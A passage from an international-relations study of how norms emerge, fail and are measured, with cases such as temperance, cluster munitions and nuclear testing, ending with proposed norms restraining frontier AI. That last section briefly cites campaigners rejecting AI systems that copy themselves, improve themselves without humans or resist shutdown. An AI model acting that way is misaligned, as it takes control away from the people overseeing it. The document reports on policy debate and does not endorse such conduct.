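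In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) re-examined both examples, along with the ban on torture and the rule that states must declare war before fighting, and argued that none of these norms died. In their view, a norm under pressure usually becomes obsolete, gives way to another norm, or survives in a modified form. It can withstand much non-compliance because it belongs to a larger structure of rules, and a norm that seems to be fading may return decades later. They think other scholars see norms dying because those scholars study one norm at a time and measure its strength by compliance.

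The history of submarine warfare gives them some support. Germany, Britain and the United States all sank merchant ships without warning in the Second World War, and nobody stopped them. Yet in 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal treated the rules on submarine warfare as still valid and found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated them. It did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the British and Americans had done the same.

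The norm against mercenaries is a harder case. Petersohn (2014), in *Reframing the Anti-mercenary norm*, asks how private military and security companies came to seem legitimate when they had at first resembled mercenaries. A mercenary had been defined as anyone who fought for pay, whether in attack or defence, and the companies' supporters set out to change what counted as combat. This is closer to modification than to disappearance, but the norm forbids much less than it used to if it allows armed companies in war zones.

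Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a norm to die. Percy and Sandholtz say a norm dies only if it ceases "to exist in any form", and by that standard almost none do, because some trace of an old rule nearly always survives. For Panke and Petersohn, a norm is dead once the practice it prohibited no longer counts as a breach, so a norm could die and later revive.

Better evidence could still settle part of the dispute. Researchers would have to write down what a norm forbids before anyone challenges it, then record what governments say when someone violates it. If violators still hide the act or make excuses, and others still object, the norm survives even if compliance is poor. If the act becomes common and neither violators nor others think it needs explaining, the norm has died, whatever has replaced it. Researchers would also need to follow the norm for several decades,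 because Percy and Sandholtz expect norms to recover when circumstances change.

The mine ban could test Percy and Sandholtz's account against Panke and Petersohn's. Percy and Sandholtz's will look better if the five states rejoin once they feel safer, or keep defending the ban for everyone else. Panke and Petersohn's will look better if governments far from Russia cite the five states' example and leave too, without much protest.

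## What is missed by studying only successful and admirable norms

Scholars took an interest in the mine ban because it had succeeded so quickly, and most of the other cases behind the life-cycle model are successes too. Finnemore and Sikkink found entrepreneurs and organizational platforms behind most of the successful norms they reviewed, but they could not learn from these cases how many unsuccessful norms had both. They and their readers also admired most of the norms they reviewed, which may have biased their conclusions in other ways.

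### Why the failures matter

Suppose a researcher had a complete list of 100 campaigns for new norms, of which 20 succeeded and 80 failed. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Feature of the campaign | Successes with it | Failures with it | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published photographs of victims | 20 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 22% (20 of 92) | 0% (0 of 8) |
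| A major power changed its government | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 60% (12 of 20) | 10% (8 of 80) |

All 20 successful campaigns used photographs, but so did most of the failures, so campaigns with photographs did barely better than the overall success rate of 20%. Someone who studied only the successes would miss this and would probably call photographs a cause. None of the eight campaigns without photographs succeeded, which might mean that photographs are necessary, but eight is too few to tell. Even if photographs made no difference, there would be about a one in six chance that all 20 successes used them.

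The same researcher would give less weight to a change of government, because eight successes occurred without one, even though it is by far the better predictor.

Researchers can still learn from successes alone that a condition is not necessary. The mine ban went ahead without the United States, so American support cannot be necessary for every norm. But to find out whether a condition improves a campaign's chances, researchers also have to study campaigns that failed.

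### Temperance

In 1884 Frances Willard, president of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union in the United States, wrote a petition asking the world's rulers to prohibit alcohol and opium. Missionaries carried it abroad, and nearly eight million people in more than fifty countries supported it. One of the missionaries, Mary Clement Leavitt, also spoke for women's suffrage on her tours and started branches of the union in New Zealand. Kate Sheppard, a leader of those branches, organized the petitions that helped New Zealand women win the vote in 1893. The temperance campaigners were less successful against alcohol. In 1911 almost 56% of New Zealand voters supported national prohibition, but the law required 60%.

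Committed leaders, an international organization and mass support are therefore not enough to establish a norm, even when the same people have just succeeded with another one. Temperance is also a difficult case for the idea that norms protecting innocent people from bodily harm spread especially well. Willard called her petition an appeal for "home protection", and campaigners presented the drinker's wife and children as victims. Keck and Sikkink could reply that the causal chain was longer than in slavery, because a brewer harms a child only through a drinker.

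Temperance is not clearly a failed norm. Between 1914 and 1920 Russia, Norway, Finland and the United States, among others, banned some or all alcoholic drinks. All four had abandoned their bans by the end of 1933. The bans never came close to covering a third of the world's states, so temperance failed by Finnemore and Sikkink's measure. But in *The Political Power of Bad Ideas*, Schrad sets out to explain why temperance laws, which he considers bad policy, spread so widely. Times Higher Education (2010) describes the book as largely an argument that political structure matters to whether policies succeed or fail.

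UCLA describes Schrad's later history, *Smashing the Liquor Machine*, as ranking temperance among the most successful transnational movements of the modern era, with supporters as different as Tolstoy, Lenin and Gandhi. Schrad also complains in *Misconceptualizing prohibition* that scholars have generalized from the United States alone. He distinguishes temperance, persuading individuals not to drink, from prohibition, forbidding people to sell alcohol. A movement could do well at one and badly at the other, so researchers have to define success before they count cases of it.

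### Napalm and cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *History* records that seven states proposed a ban on these weapons in 1974. The group, led by Sweden, also wanted to ban napalm. When governments finished the UN convention on conventional weapons in 1980, they restricted the use of napalm and other incendiary weapons but not cluster munitions.

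Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, asked why. Both weapons caused terrible injuries, and American forces had used both on a large scale in Vietnam. Governments discussed them in the same forums, and the ICRC put both on the agenda. None of these shared factors can explain why states adopted a rule on only one of them. The ICRC is one of the gatekeepers whose refusal can make a cause fail, but here the cause failed even though the ICRC agreed to help.

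Rosert's explanation is salience, the amount of attention an issue gets. She analysed *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and negotiation records from 1945 to 1980. In the newspapers, napalm received 7.3 times as much attention as cluster munitions and was the subject of 14 times as many demonstrations, public statements and similar events.

During the Korean War, newspapers mentioned napalm regularly for a year before they published anything blaming governments for using it, and for almost two years before people began to mobilize against it. This early attention made it easier for the issue to return during the Vietnam War. Cluster munitions were briefly in the news in 1978, when Israel used American ones against civilian targets in Lebanon, but nothing followed to keep them there.

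UN secretaries-general called for action on napalm but largely ignored cluster munitions. When a proposal on cluster munitions met resistance, its sponsors turned to weapons on which agreement looked more likely. By the final negotiations, only Mexico was still pressing for a ban on cluster munitions.

Napalm and cluster munitions also differed in ways other than the attention they received. Many people particularly fear burning to death, and napalm had become a symbol of an unpopular war. Reports also explained how napalm injured people but were vaguer about cluster munitions. Rosert accepts that attention, framing and protest can reinforce one another. The order of events suggests that attention was more than a by-product of campaigning, but two weapons are too few to show how much attention mattered on its own.

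Campaigners later won the ban that those seven states had failed to get. They launched an international coalition in November 2003, but The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* reports only minimal progress in the UN forum between 2004 and 2006. In the summer of 2006 Israel fired cluster munitions containing millions of small bombs into southern Lebanon. Norway then began separate negotiations, and 107 governments adopted a treaty in May 2008, according to the Acronym Institute. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster Munitions* notes that the negotiations followed the model of the mine ban.

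Israel's use of the weapon in Lebanon had caused only a brief scandal in 1978. By 2006, a coalition already existed to respond to such use, and it had an earlier treaty to copy. The weapon's effects on the human body had not changed, so they cannot explain both the failure and the success. Many other things had changed, and it is harder to say which of them made the difference. Rosert returned to the two outcomes in *Norm Emergence as Agenda Diffusion* (2019), which treats the emergence of a norm as the spread of an issue from one agenda to another.

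The delay also shows that a campaign judged a failure can later succeed. Anyone classifying campaigns in 1990 would have counted the one against cluster bombs as a failure. In Arms Control Wonk (2013), a specialist who had written about these weapons in the 1970s recalled that a norm against using them was then "completely beyond the pale".

Other successful norms may have contributed to the delay. HSFK's *Permissive Effects of International Norms* describes Rosert's doctoral research, which tested whether the norms against incendiary weapons and land mines had delayed a norm against cluster munitions. She took the idea from Nina Tannenwald, who argued that prohibiting one weapon can make others seem acceptable by comparison. If the land mine norm did have this effect, a history of the mine ban alone would leave out one of its harmful effects.

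### Norms that did harm

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that no norm is bad from the point of view of the people promoting it. Their examples include slavery, racial superiority, the divine right of kings and imperialism, which some people believed in and others thought inevitable or could not refuse. The life-cycle model should therefore apply to harmful norms as well as admirable ones.

One such norm was the nineteenth-century "standard of civilization", which Gerrit Gong studied in a 1984 book. European governments treated a country as a full member of international society only if they judged it civilized. The requirements included protecting foreigners' lives and property, running a working bureaucracy and observing European international law. Countries that fell short, such as China, Siam and Japan, had to accept treaties that let foreigners answer to their own consuls instead of local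 courts.

Japan rewrote its laws on European lines, partly to escape these treaties, and in 1894 Britain agreed to give up its consular courts there. Japan had already forced a similar treaty on Korea in 1876. Much of this looks like socialization, since Japan wanted other states to accept it, changed its institutions to gain their approval and applied the standard to a weaker neighbour. But the European powers and the United States had used or threatened force to get the treaties. A model built on women's suffrage and the Red Cross is likely to understate how often norms spread by force.

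Drug prohibition is a more recent case. Nadelmann (1990) studied it alongside the bans on piracy and slavery in *Global prohibition regimes*. He agreed that moral motives helped create such bans, but his list of motives included fear, prejudice, paternalism and "the compulsion to proselytize" as well as humanitarian feeling. Finnemore and Sikkink describe moral campaigners more favorably, as motivated by empathy, altruism and commitment to ideals.

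Nadelmann also described a sequence of four or five stages, quoted at length in *Nadelman* (2008), a set of reading notes from To Prove Nothing. An activity that most societies accept comes to be seen as evil, campaigners demand that all states outlaw it, and criminal laws and treaties against it spread around the world. In some cases a fifth stage follows, in which the activity becomes rare. Whether that happens depends largely on how easily police can suppress the activity. The life-cycle model has no corresponding stage because it ends when people take the norm for granted.

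The number of states that have adopted a norm does not show whether it has done any good. According to the World Bank, 180 states had joined the main drug treaty of 1961 by 2005, and every national government accepted the principle of prohibition. Few norms have been adopted more widely. Yet drug trafficking has not become rare, and Nadelmann later called global prohibition "clearly a costly disaster" in an article quoted in Reason's *The Prospects for Global Drug Legalization*. Supporters of prohibition can argue that more people would use drugs without it.

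Willard's petition had asked for action on both alcohol and opium, but governments built a worldwide system of control only for drugs. Nadelmann observed that global prohibitions tend to mirror the criminal laws of the states that have dominated world politics. Drinking was an ordinary part of life in most of those states. Several colonial governments profited from opium and defended it, but the United States pressed for international controls from 1909. The victors of the First World War then wrote the 1912 opium convention into the Treaty of Versailles, so that countries ratifying the peace also accepted the convention. Willard's campaign brought the same commitment and methods to both causes, so the comparison suggests that the habits and power of leading states mattered more here than the skill of the campaigners.

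### Conservative campaigners

Early research on transnational campaigns dealt mainly with human rights, the environment and global justice. In *The Global Right Wing and Theories of Transnational Advocacy*, Bob objected that scholars had built their theories on "progressive" networks and seldom noticed that these usually faced organized opponents.

Bob's book on those opponents, *The Global Right Wing and the Clash of World Politics* (2012), covers the campaigns over gun control and gay rights mentioned earlier. According to Duquesne University's *When Right and Left Collide*, the book examines what he calls the "Baptist-burqa" network, an alliance of conservative Christian groups and Muslim countries against gay rights. In Duck of Minerva's *The Global Right Wing* (2012), Bob describes how legal groups in the network fought hate speech laws in Sweden and helped bring American-style "defense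 of marriage" laws to Romania. They then used the results at home in the fight over Proposition 8, a Californian ballot measure against same-sex marriage.

These campaigners had moral convictions, organizations and contacts abroad, like the ones in the standard cases. The life-cycle model can accommodate them, but it doesn't explain what happens when two sets of entrepreneurs work against each other. Bob argues that a frame usually meets a rival frame of about equal strength, and that when campaigners graft a new norm onto an old one, opponents try to break the connection. If he is right, nobody can judge how well a tactic works without also knowing what the other side did.

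Brazil, one of Bob's cases, held a referendum in October 2005 on banning the sale of guns to civilians. Early polls had shown a large majority in favour, but after a campaign in which opponents presented gun ownership as a right, almost 64% voted against the ban. Someone who studied only the gun control movement could easily have blamed the movement's mistakes for the result.

Bob's own choice of cases also has a selection problem. Aidnography's *The Global Right Wing and the Clash of World Politics (Book review)* (2012) notes his admission that choosing "culture-war issues" may have biased the book somewhat. Gun control and gay rights were bound to produce fierce opposition from citizens' groups, whereas the mine ban faced opposition from governments and armies but not from a mass movement.

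### How far scholars have corrected the bias

Critics conclude that the field modelled all norms on liberal Western ones, which can affect its theory as well as its choice of examples. Finnemore and Sikkink reported James Lee Ray and Neta Crawford's view that a long trend towards "humanizing" outsiders helped to end slavery and colonialism, and might one day end war between states. A researcher who studied only abolition, women's suffrage and the Red Cross would probably see such a trend even if it didn't exist. Finnemore had argued that contradictions among the dominant global norms were a reason to doubt that they were moving in any particular direction.

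Finnemore and Sikkink also thought Western norms spread more easily because governments imitate states they regard as successful. That may be true of women's suffrage, but it doesn't fully explain why Japan adopted European law.

The early work has a good defence. In the 1990s constructivists were trying to show sceptics that norms mattered at all, and a few clear successes were enough to show it. Finnemore and Sikkink called their hypotheses about tipping points tentative, discussed temperance as a failure and never claimed that norms had to be good.

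Scholars have since studied many more failures. Rosert lists seven studies of norms that did not emerge, published between 2007 and 2013, on subjects including interwar disarmament, whaling, gun control and stateless people. Three are by Carpenter, who later wrote about the causes that gatekeepers rejected. Other scholars have examined resistance to norms and the decline of norms that once succeeded. Conservative campaigners also get more attention now. Bob's chapter on pro-gun groups appeared in a 2010 volume that Finnemore co-edited, and *A diverse and global right* treats the radical right as a transnational movement with its own ideas.

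Larger samples also help, because they can include organizations that did not adopt a norm, which histories of a single success tend to leave out. *Norm Adoption by International Organizations, 1980-2015* (Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues, 2018) is the first large statistical comparison of how norms spread among international organizations. But the norms it gives as examples, such as sustainable development and gender equality, had all spread widely already, and most scholars in the field would approve of them.

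Research on campaign strategy has changed less. Rosert and Sauer's *How not to stop the killer robots* compares the campaign against killer robots with two successful ones, for bans on blinding lasers and land mines. Petrova's *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (2019) compares the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions, which were also both successes. These comparisons help explain how a ban came about, but they don't show how many failed campaigns did the same things.

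Scholars have done much to correct their neglect of opponents and of norms in decline. They have made a decent start on studying failures, but less progress on harmful norms. They still have nothing like the complete list of campaigns in the invented table. Such a list would be hard to compile, because a campaign that never finds an organization to support it may leave hardly any records.

### What campaigners can infer

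Campaigners can learn from the theory how earlier norms succeeded, what obstacles they met and which kinds of pressure worked on which governments, but not how likely their own campaign is to succeed. The campaign that banned land mines had devoted leaders, an international organization and a vivid way of presenting the harm, but so did Willard's, which failed.

Estimating the odds that a proposed norm will succeed requires counting all the attempts, and the negotiations that restricted napalm are one of the few cases where that is possible. Governments had proposed seven kinds of weapon for restriction, and by 1980 they had agreed on rules for three: incendiary weapons, mines and booby traps, and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. But this success rate of three in seven covers only weapons that had already reached a treaty conference, and nobody knows how many others had critics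 who never got that far.

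## How to tell which stage a norm has reached

Campaigners who can't calculate their odds of success can still try to work out which stage their norm has reached. The stage affects their tactics, because in the life-cycle model a new norm needs persuasion, while one that is already spreading needs pressure on the states that hold out. But the stages differ mainly in why governments comply, and nobody can observe those reasons directly.

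Conduct is easier to observe, but inferring a norm from conduct and then using the norm to explain that conduct is circular, as described earlier. If armies began using blinding lasers, a researcher who had inferred a strong norm from their past restraint could simply say the norm had weakened. Researchers therefore need evidence of a norm's strength that is separate from the conduct they want to explain.

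### What each kind of evidence can hide

Signatures and ratifications are easy to count, but governments can join a treaty without intending to keep it, as many did with human rights treaties. A norm can also be stronger than treaty law suggests. Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, cite work by Sarah Percy, who found a strong norm against mercenaries despite weak treaty law. Simmons and Jo also warn against reading too much into United Nations resolutions, since governments may vote for the same compromise text for very different reasons.

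A treaty's entry into force is a poor marker of a norm's tipping point, though Finnemore and Sikkink suggested it as a rough one. Negotiators choose how many ratifications a treaty needs. The convention against torture needed 20, the mine ban 40 and the Rome Statute 60, but that is little reason to think a norm against mines needs twice as much support as a norm against torture.

Official justifications reveal more, but they can be vague. Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, separates the "frame" of an argument, the rule a government invokes, from its "claim", the action it thinks the rule requires. President George W. Bush repeatedly said that the United States did not torture. He evidently thought the ban was worth invoking, but he did not say which treatment of prisoners he took it to forbid. Researchers can also interpret justifications too generously. If they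 count praise, excuses and denials all as evidence for a norm, no statement could count against it.

Many scholars prefer to look at how other states react to a violation. But governments condemn their rivals more readily than their friends. In 2014, 58 states sponsored a Security Council resolution that would have referred the war in Syria to the International Criminal Court, and Russia and China vetoed it. Simmons and Jo note that fewer than half of the court's members had sponsored the resolution, and that nearly 70% of the sponsors were European. Such limited support is a worrying sign for the norm that people who commit atrocities should face trial. But a government could accept that norm and still decline to sponsor the resolution, because it did not want to offend Russia or doubted that this court should handle the case.

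A condemnation can also change the norm. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch 2023) examines how European human rights institutions defined torture while judging Greece and Britain in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that British interrogation methods in Northern Ireland were inhuman and degrading but not torture. The US Justice Department cited this ruling in 2002 to support a narrow definition of torture. Someone who recorded only the condemnation would have missed the part of the ruling that later helped the norm's opponents.

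National laws are stronger evidence of a state's commitment to a norm than signatures, because they can commit police, courts and money. Yet a government may pass a law and never set up an office to carry it out, as Ukraine did with its laws on minorities. Parliaments may also legislate because they no longer trust officials to follow a norm without a law, which was one reason for the 2015 American law on interrogation.

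Conduct that fits a norm may have nothing to do with it. Austria, for example, does not hunt whales, but it also has no coast. Compliance is better evidence of a norm when a government could break the rule and has something to gain from doing so. Violations can also mislead, since people often break rules they accept as legitimate.

Silence is the hardest evidence to interpret, because when nobody discusses a rule, everyone may take it for granted or it may not exist. Stimmer treats silence as indecision while several readings of a norm are still competing, and as tacit approval once one reading is likely to prevail. At that point, Stimmer reasons, states that disagree have an incentive to object before an unwelcome precedent binds them. This approach works well for legal disputes but helps less with identifying a norm's stage, because the researcher has to know roughly how far the norm has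 progressed before interpreting the silence.

When nobody discusses a norm, one way to tell whether it has been internalized is to wait until an official proposes violating it. If it has, colleagues should be shocked or think the official has misunderstood something. If they calmly discuss the pros and cons, the norm was weaker than it looked. If they don't see what rule the proposal would break, there was probably no norm.

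### Published ways of measuring norms

Simmons and Jo find that most researchers now combine evidence about the rules, what states do, and how others respond to violations. But Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, report that assessments of norms' robustness still vary widely and often lead to competing conclusions.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro offered an early scheme in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997). He judged a norm's robustness by three qualities:

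- **Specificity:** how clearly the rule defines what it permits and forbids.
- **Durability:** how long the rule has existed and how well it has survived challenges.
- **Concordance:** how widely governments accept the rule in diplomatic discussions and treaties.

Legro applied the scheme to three limits on warfare as they stood before the Second World War and compared the results with what happened during the war. He rated the rules on submarine warfare the most robust, followed by the ban on gas and then the limits on bombing civilians. Yet navies soon sank merchant ships without warning, while armies did not use gas on the battlefield. He thought the habits and doctrines of each country's armed forces explained the difference better than the strength of the norms did.

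His study shows the value of measuring a norm separately from conduct, because doing so allowed the evidence to contradict the theory. The separation is incomplete, however, because judging a norm's durability requires asking whether it survived earlier violations, which are themselves conduct.

Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon (2021), in *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations*, define a norm's strength as the extent of collective expectations about a principled idea. They measure it by how far states and others agree with the idea and how far international institutions have built it into their rules and work. They applied these measures to two norms about how countries should deal with past atrocities. Legal accountability, which means putting the perpetrators on trial, became a norm in the early 1990s and is now strong, while truth-seeking, for example through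 a public commission, emerged later and remains weak.

This scheme measures a norm's strength without looking at behaviour, so researchers can use it to test whether strong norms change behaviour. But a government can easily express agreement, and an institution can keep promoting an idea after its members have lost interest. The scheme is therefore better at detecting a cascade than at showing whether anyone has internalized the norm.

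Simmons and Jo consider who supports a norm as well as how many do. In their view, a norm is more robust if its supporters come from different regions and cultures, include people outside government, and work through institutions at several levels. One of their arguments is that a single shock is less likely to turn every supporter against a norm if their circumstances differ, just as an investor who owns very different assets is unlikely to lose money on all of them at once. The mine ban fits this argument, since the threat from Russia led five neighbouring countries to leave but gave members in Africa or Latin America no reason to follow.

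They applied the approach to international criminal law, the rules that make individuals answerable for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Their evidence included:

- **Rebel groups:** about 60 of some 300 groups active between 1980 and 2015 had made commitments to humanitarian rules.
- **Public opinion:** in Kenya, whose president the International Criminal Court had summoned, 61% agreed that prosecutions by the court were important in fighting impunity.
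- **Institutions:** the Security Council had set up tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and these had convicted people.

They concluded that the core norms were robust, but that people still disputed where and how to apply them. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Up to 87% of Kenya's Luo, who mostly opposed the president, supported the court, compared with 34% to 44% of the two groups that mostly backed him. Many Kenyans may therefore have answered based on their view of the president. Rebels also have other reasons to promise good conduct, such as winning sympathy abroad.

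Simmons and Jo also use diversity as both a cause of robustness and a measure of it, which creates a new version of the circular argument. Testing whether diverse support makes norms last would require measuring diversity at one date and then seeing which norms survived.

### Inferring support from many imperfect signs

All these schemes leave the researcher to decide how much weight each piece of evidence deserves. Girard (2020), in *Reconciling the Theoretical and Empirical Study of International Norms*, instead estimates the weights from the data with a statistical model. The method, item-response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners infer a pupil's ability from which questions the pupil answers correctly, taking into account that some questions are harder than others. Girard treats countries as the pupils and laws as the questions, and infers how far each country has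 adopted the norm.

In its standard form, the model gives the probability *P* that a country has a particular law in a particular year:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*s* − *b*)))

Here *s* is the country's unobserved level of support for the norm. The law's difficulty, *b*, is the level of support at which a country has a 50% chance of having the law. *a* measures how sharply the law separates supporters from non-supporters. A law that governments pass for unrelated reasons would have an *a* close to zero, so it would have little effect on the model's estimate of *s*.

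Suppose *a* is 1 for two laws on gay rights. Legalizing gay relationships is easy, with a difficulty of −1, and allowing same-sex marriage is hard, with a difficulty of 2. A country with support of 0.5 has an 82% chance of having the easy law and an 18% chance of having the hard one. For a country with support of 2.5, the chances are 97% and 62%. Most of the difference between the two countries is in the hard law, but a simple count would give both laws the same weight.

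The model also needs an assumption about change over time, typically that support this year equals support last year plus a random change, or *s*(*t*) = *s*(*t* − 1) + *u*(*t*), where *u*(*t*) is usually small. This keeps the estimate from jumping whenever one parliament passes or repeals a law. Girard modified this assumption to reflect what researchers know about the subject, then applied the model to the norm of equality for lesbian, gay and bisexual people, using 13 laws and policies in 196 countries from 1990 to 2017. The results broadly matched the predictions of norm theories.

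A model like this can show when many countries began to move and which ones lagged behind. It also gives a margin of error, which a simple count of ratifications does not. But it assumes that one underlying quantity explains all the laws. If governments pass them to please donors, the model's estimates of support will actually measure that motive. The model also can't show whether officials follow the laws out of habit or fear of criticism, so it is better evidence of a norm's spread than of its internalization.

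### Nuclear test explosions

The norm against nuclear tests shows how far the indicators can diverge. Between 1945 and 1996, countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear weapons tests, or about forty a year. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all such tests. By 2025, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force, because it requires ratification by all 44 named states with nuclear technology. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty would already be in force under the rule used for the Mine Ban Treaty, which required ratification by any forty states.

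The 178 ratifications are weak evidence that the norm against nuclear testing has cascaded, because most of those states had no nuclear weapons to test and so gave up little. The treaty's failure to enter into force is also weak evidence that the norm has stalled, since one government can keep it out of force whatever the rest of the world thinks.

States seem to be following the norm against nuclear testing. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and between then and the end of 2025 the only known nuclear explosions were six by North Korea, the last in 2017. But the United States had less reason to test, because it had already carried out more than a thousand tests and could maintain its weapons with computer models and "subcritical" experiments, which do not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. China had carried out only 45 tests and had more to learn from new ones, so its restraint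 would be better evidence of a norm.

Reactions to nuclear tests support the same conclusion, with some reservations. The Security Council unanimously condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests, and both countries soon announced that they would stop testing. China and Russia also voted for sanctions after North Korea's first test in 2006. However, governments objected to North Korea having nuclear weapons at all, so their reaction is weaker evidence of a norm against testing itself. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on India and Pakistan in 2001, when it wanted help after the September 11 attacks.

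American law made restraint on nuclear testing conditional from the start. In 1992 Congress prohibited tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the test ban treaty. In 2023 Russia said it was withdrawing its ratification to match the American position and would not test unless the United States did.

At the end of October 2025, Donald Trump announced that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin nevertheless told Russian officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for tests. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it. The head of the treaty's organization said its monitoring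 network had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time, though a very small explosion could escape detection.

These statements make it hard to argue that the nuclear powers have internalized the norm, because Trump and Putin both treated testing as an option whose merits depend on what rivals do. The norm still seems to have some influence. Trump justified his order by saying that others were already testing, and China denied the accusation instead of defending a right to test. But a government might also deny having tested because it fears starting a round of tests that would help its rivals.

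The measurement schemes help locate the weakness. The norm against nuclear testing looks fairly strong on Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon's indicators, since most states endorse it and an organization in Vienna runs a worldwide detection network even though the treaty is not in force. The norm is weaker on specificity, one of Legro's criteria, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion and governments have argued about very small ones. The most serious problem appears under Simmons and Jo's approach. Support is wide, but the states that could test are all vulnerable to the same shock, since a test by one would give the others a reason to follow.

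The norm has therefore probably passed through a cascade among states in general, but the nuclear powers observe it largely as a bargain with one another. Assigning a single stage to the whole world would hide this difference. Researchers need to say whose acceptance they are judging, and for this norm the nuclear powers matter most.

### A checklist

Price concluded that no number of states or amount of practice can settle whether a norm exists. The one-third threshold is at best a reason to start looking for the signs below.

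| Stage | What to look for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Campaigners ask particular actors to do a particular thing, and the first governments adopt the norm after persuasion or pressure at home | Supporters cannot agree on who must do what, so they share only a general principle |
| Cascade | Adoption speeds up, even in countries with little domestic campaigning, and governments that hold out start to explain themselves | The new adopters were all responding to something else, such as one donor's demands or the same war, or they give up nothing by joining |
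| Internalization | Officials comply without debate, even when a violation would be useful and easy to hide, and a proposal to break the norm shocks their colleagues | A government openly weighs a violation as an ordinary option, or complies only as long as its rivals do |

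## Who is promoting restraint in frontier AI, and who opposes it

Hardly anyone defends reckless development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but people who campaign against it use the word "reckless" for different things. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that Nobel laureates meeting in Rome in July 2026 asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. An American coalition had already applied the word to AI design. Under the heading "No Reckless Architectures", the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) rejects systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human help, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. In November, critics of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models,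 condemned its "reckless bid for technological dominance" (Future of Life Institute, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

Under Jurkovich's definition, opposition to recklessness is still a moral principle and not a norm, because it does not specify who must do what. Campaigners have made four proposals that are more specific.

### Four proposed norms

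The most far-reaching proposal would forbid superintelligence, AI that would outperform the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, proposed this in a one-sentence statement in October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the statement as calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said this was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers but does not say who would judge whether scientists agree or the public approves.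 Governments would also have to enforce the prohibition before anyone violated it, since by then superintelligence would already exist.

A second group wants governments to forbid particular uses and behaviours of AI, whatever the benefits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, asks for "an international agreement on red lines for AI", with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organizers give examples of possible bans, such as on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or pass as human without disclosure, but they endorse no specific ban and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. This vagueness makes the call easy to sign, as Krook and True would predict, because each signer can imagine different red lines.

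Outside testing is a milder demand. In September 2026 a group of governments led by Norway and Finland asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A company that released a model without such testing would be fairly easy to spot. But a company could have every model tested and still improve them as fast as before. Testing before release also misses models that a company uses only internally, for example to do its own research.

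In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as companies automate AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted the option because no company or country can currently slow everyone at once.

| Proposed norm | Who would have to act | What would break it | What supporters leave open |
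|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | AI developers | Building it before then | Who judges whether they agree |
| Red lines | Governments, then developers and users | Crossing a line | Where the lines are |
| Outside testing before release | AI companies | Releasing a model that no independent tester has examined | What happens if a model does badly |
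| An ability to slow the frontier deliberately | Governments, starting with the United States | Refusing to help develop the tools | When to use them |

Outside testing comes closest to Jurkovich's definition of a norm. It is also the proposal that would change the pace of development least.

The campaigns overlap most on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build their own successors. In September 2026 two of the groups that had organized the red lines campaign made limiting it their main demand. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and the three groups want governments to turn these into a common threshold that outsiders can verify. The red lines organizers moved towards choosing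 a line but did not say how much automation would cross it.

### The campaigners and their platforms

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had already published a letter asking for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed it. The 2025 statement calls for a ban only on superintelligence, to last until certain conditions are met rather than for a fixed period.

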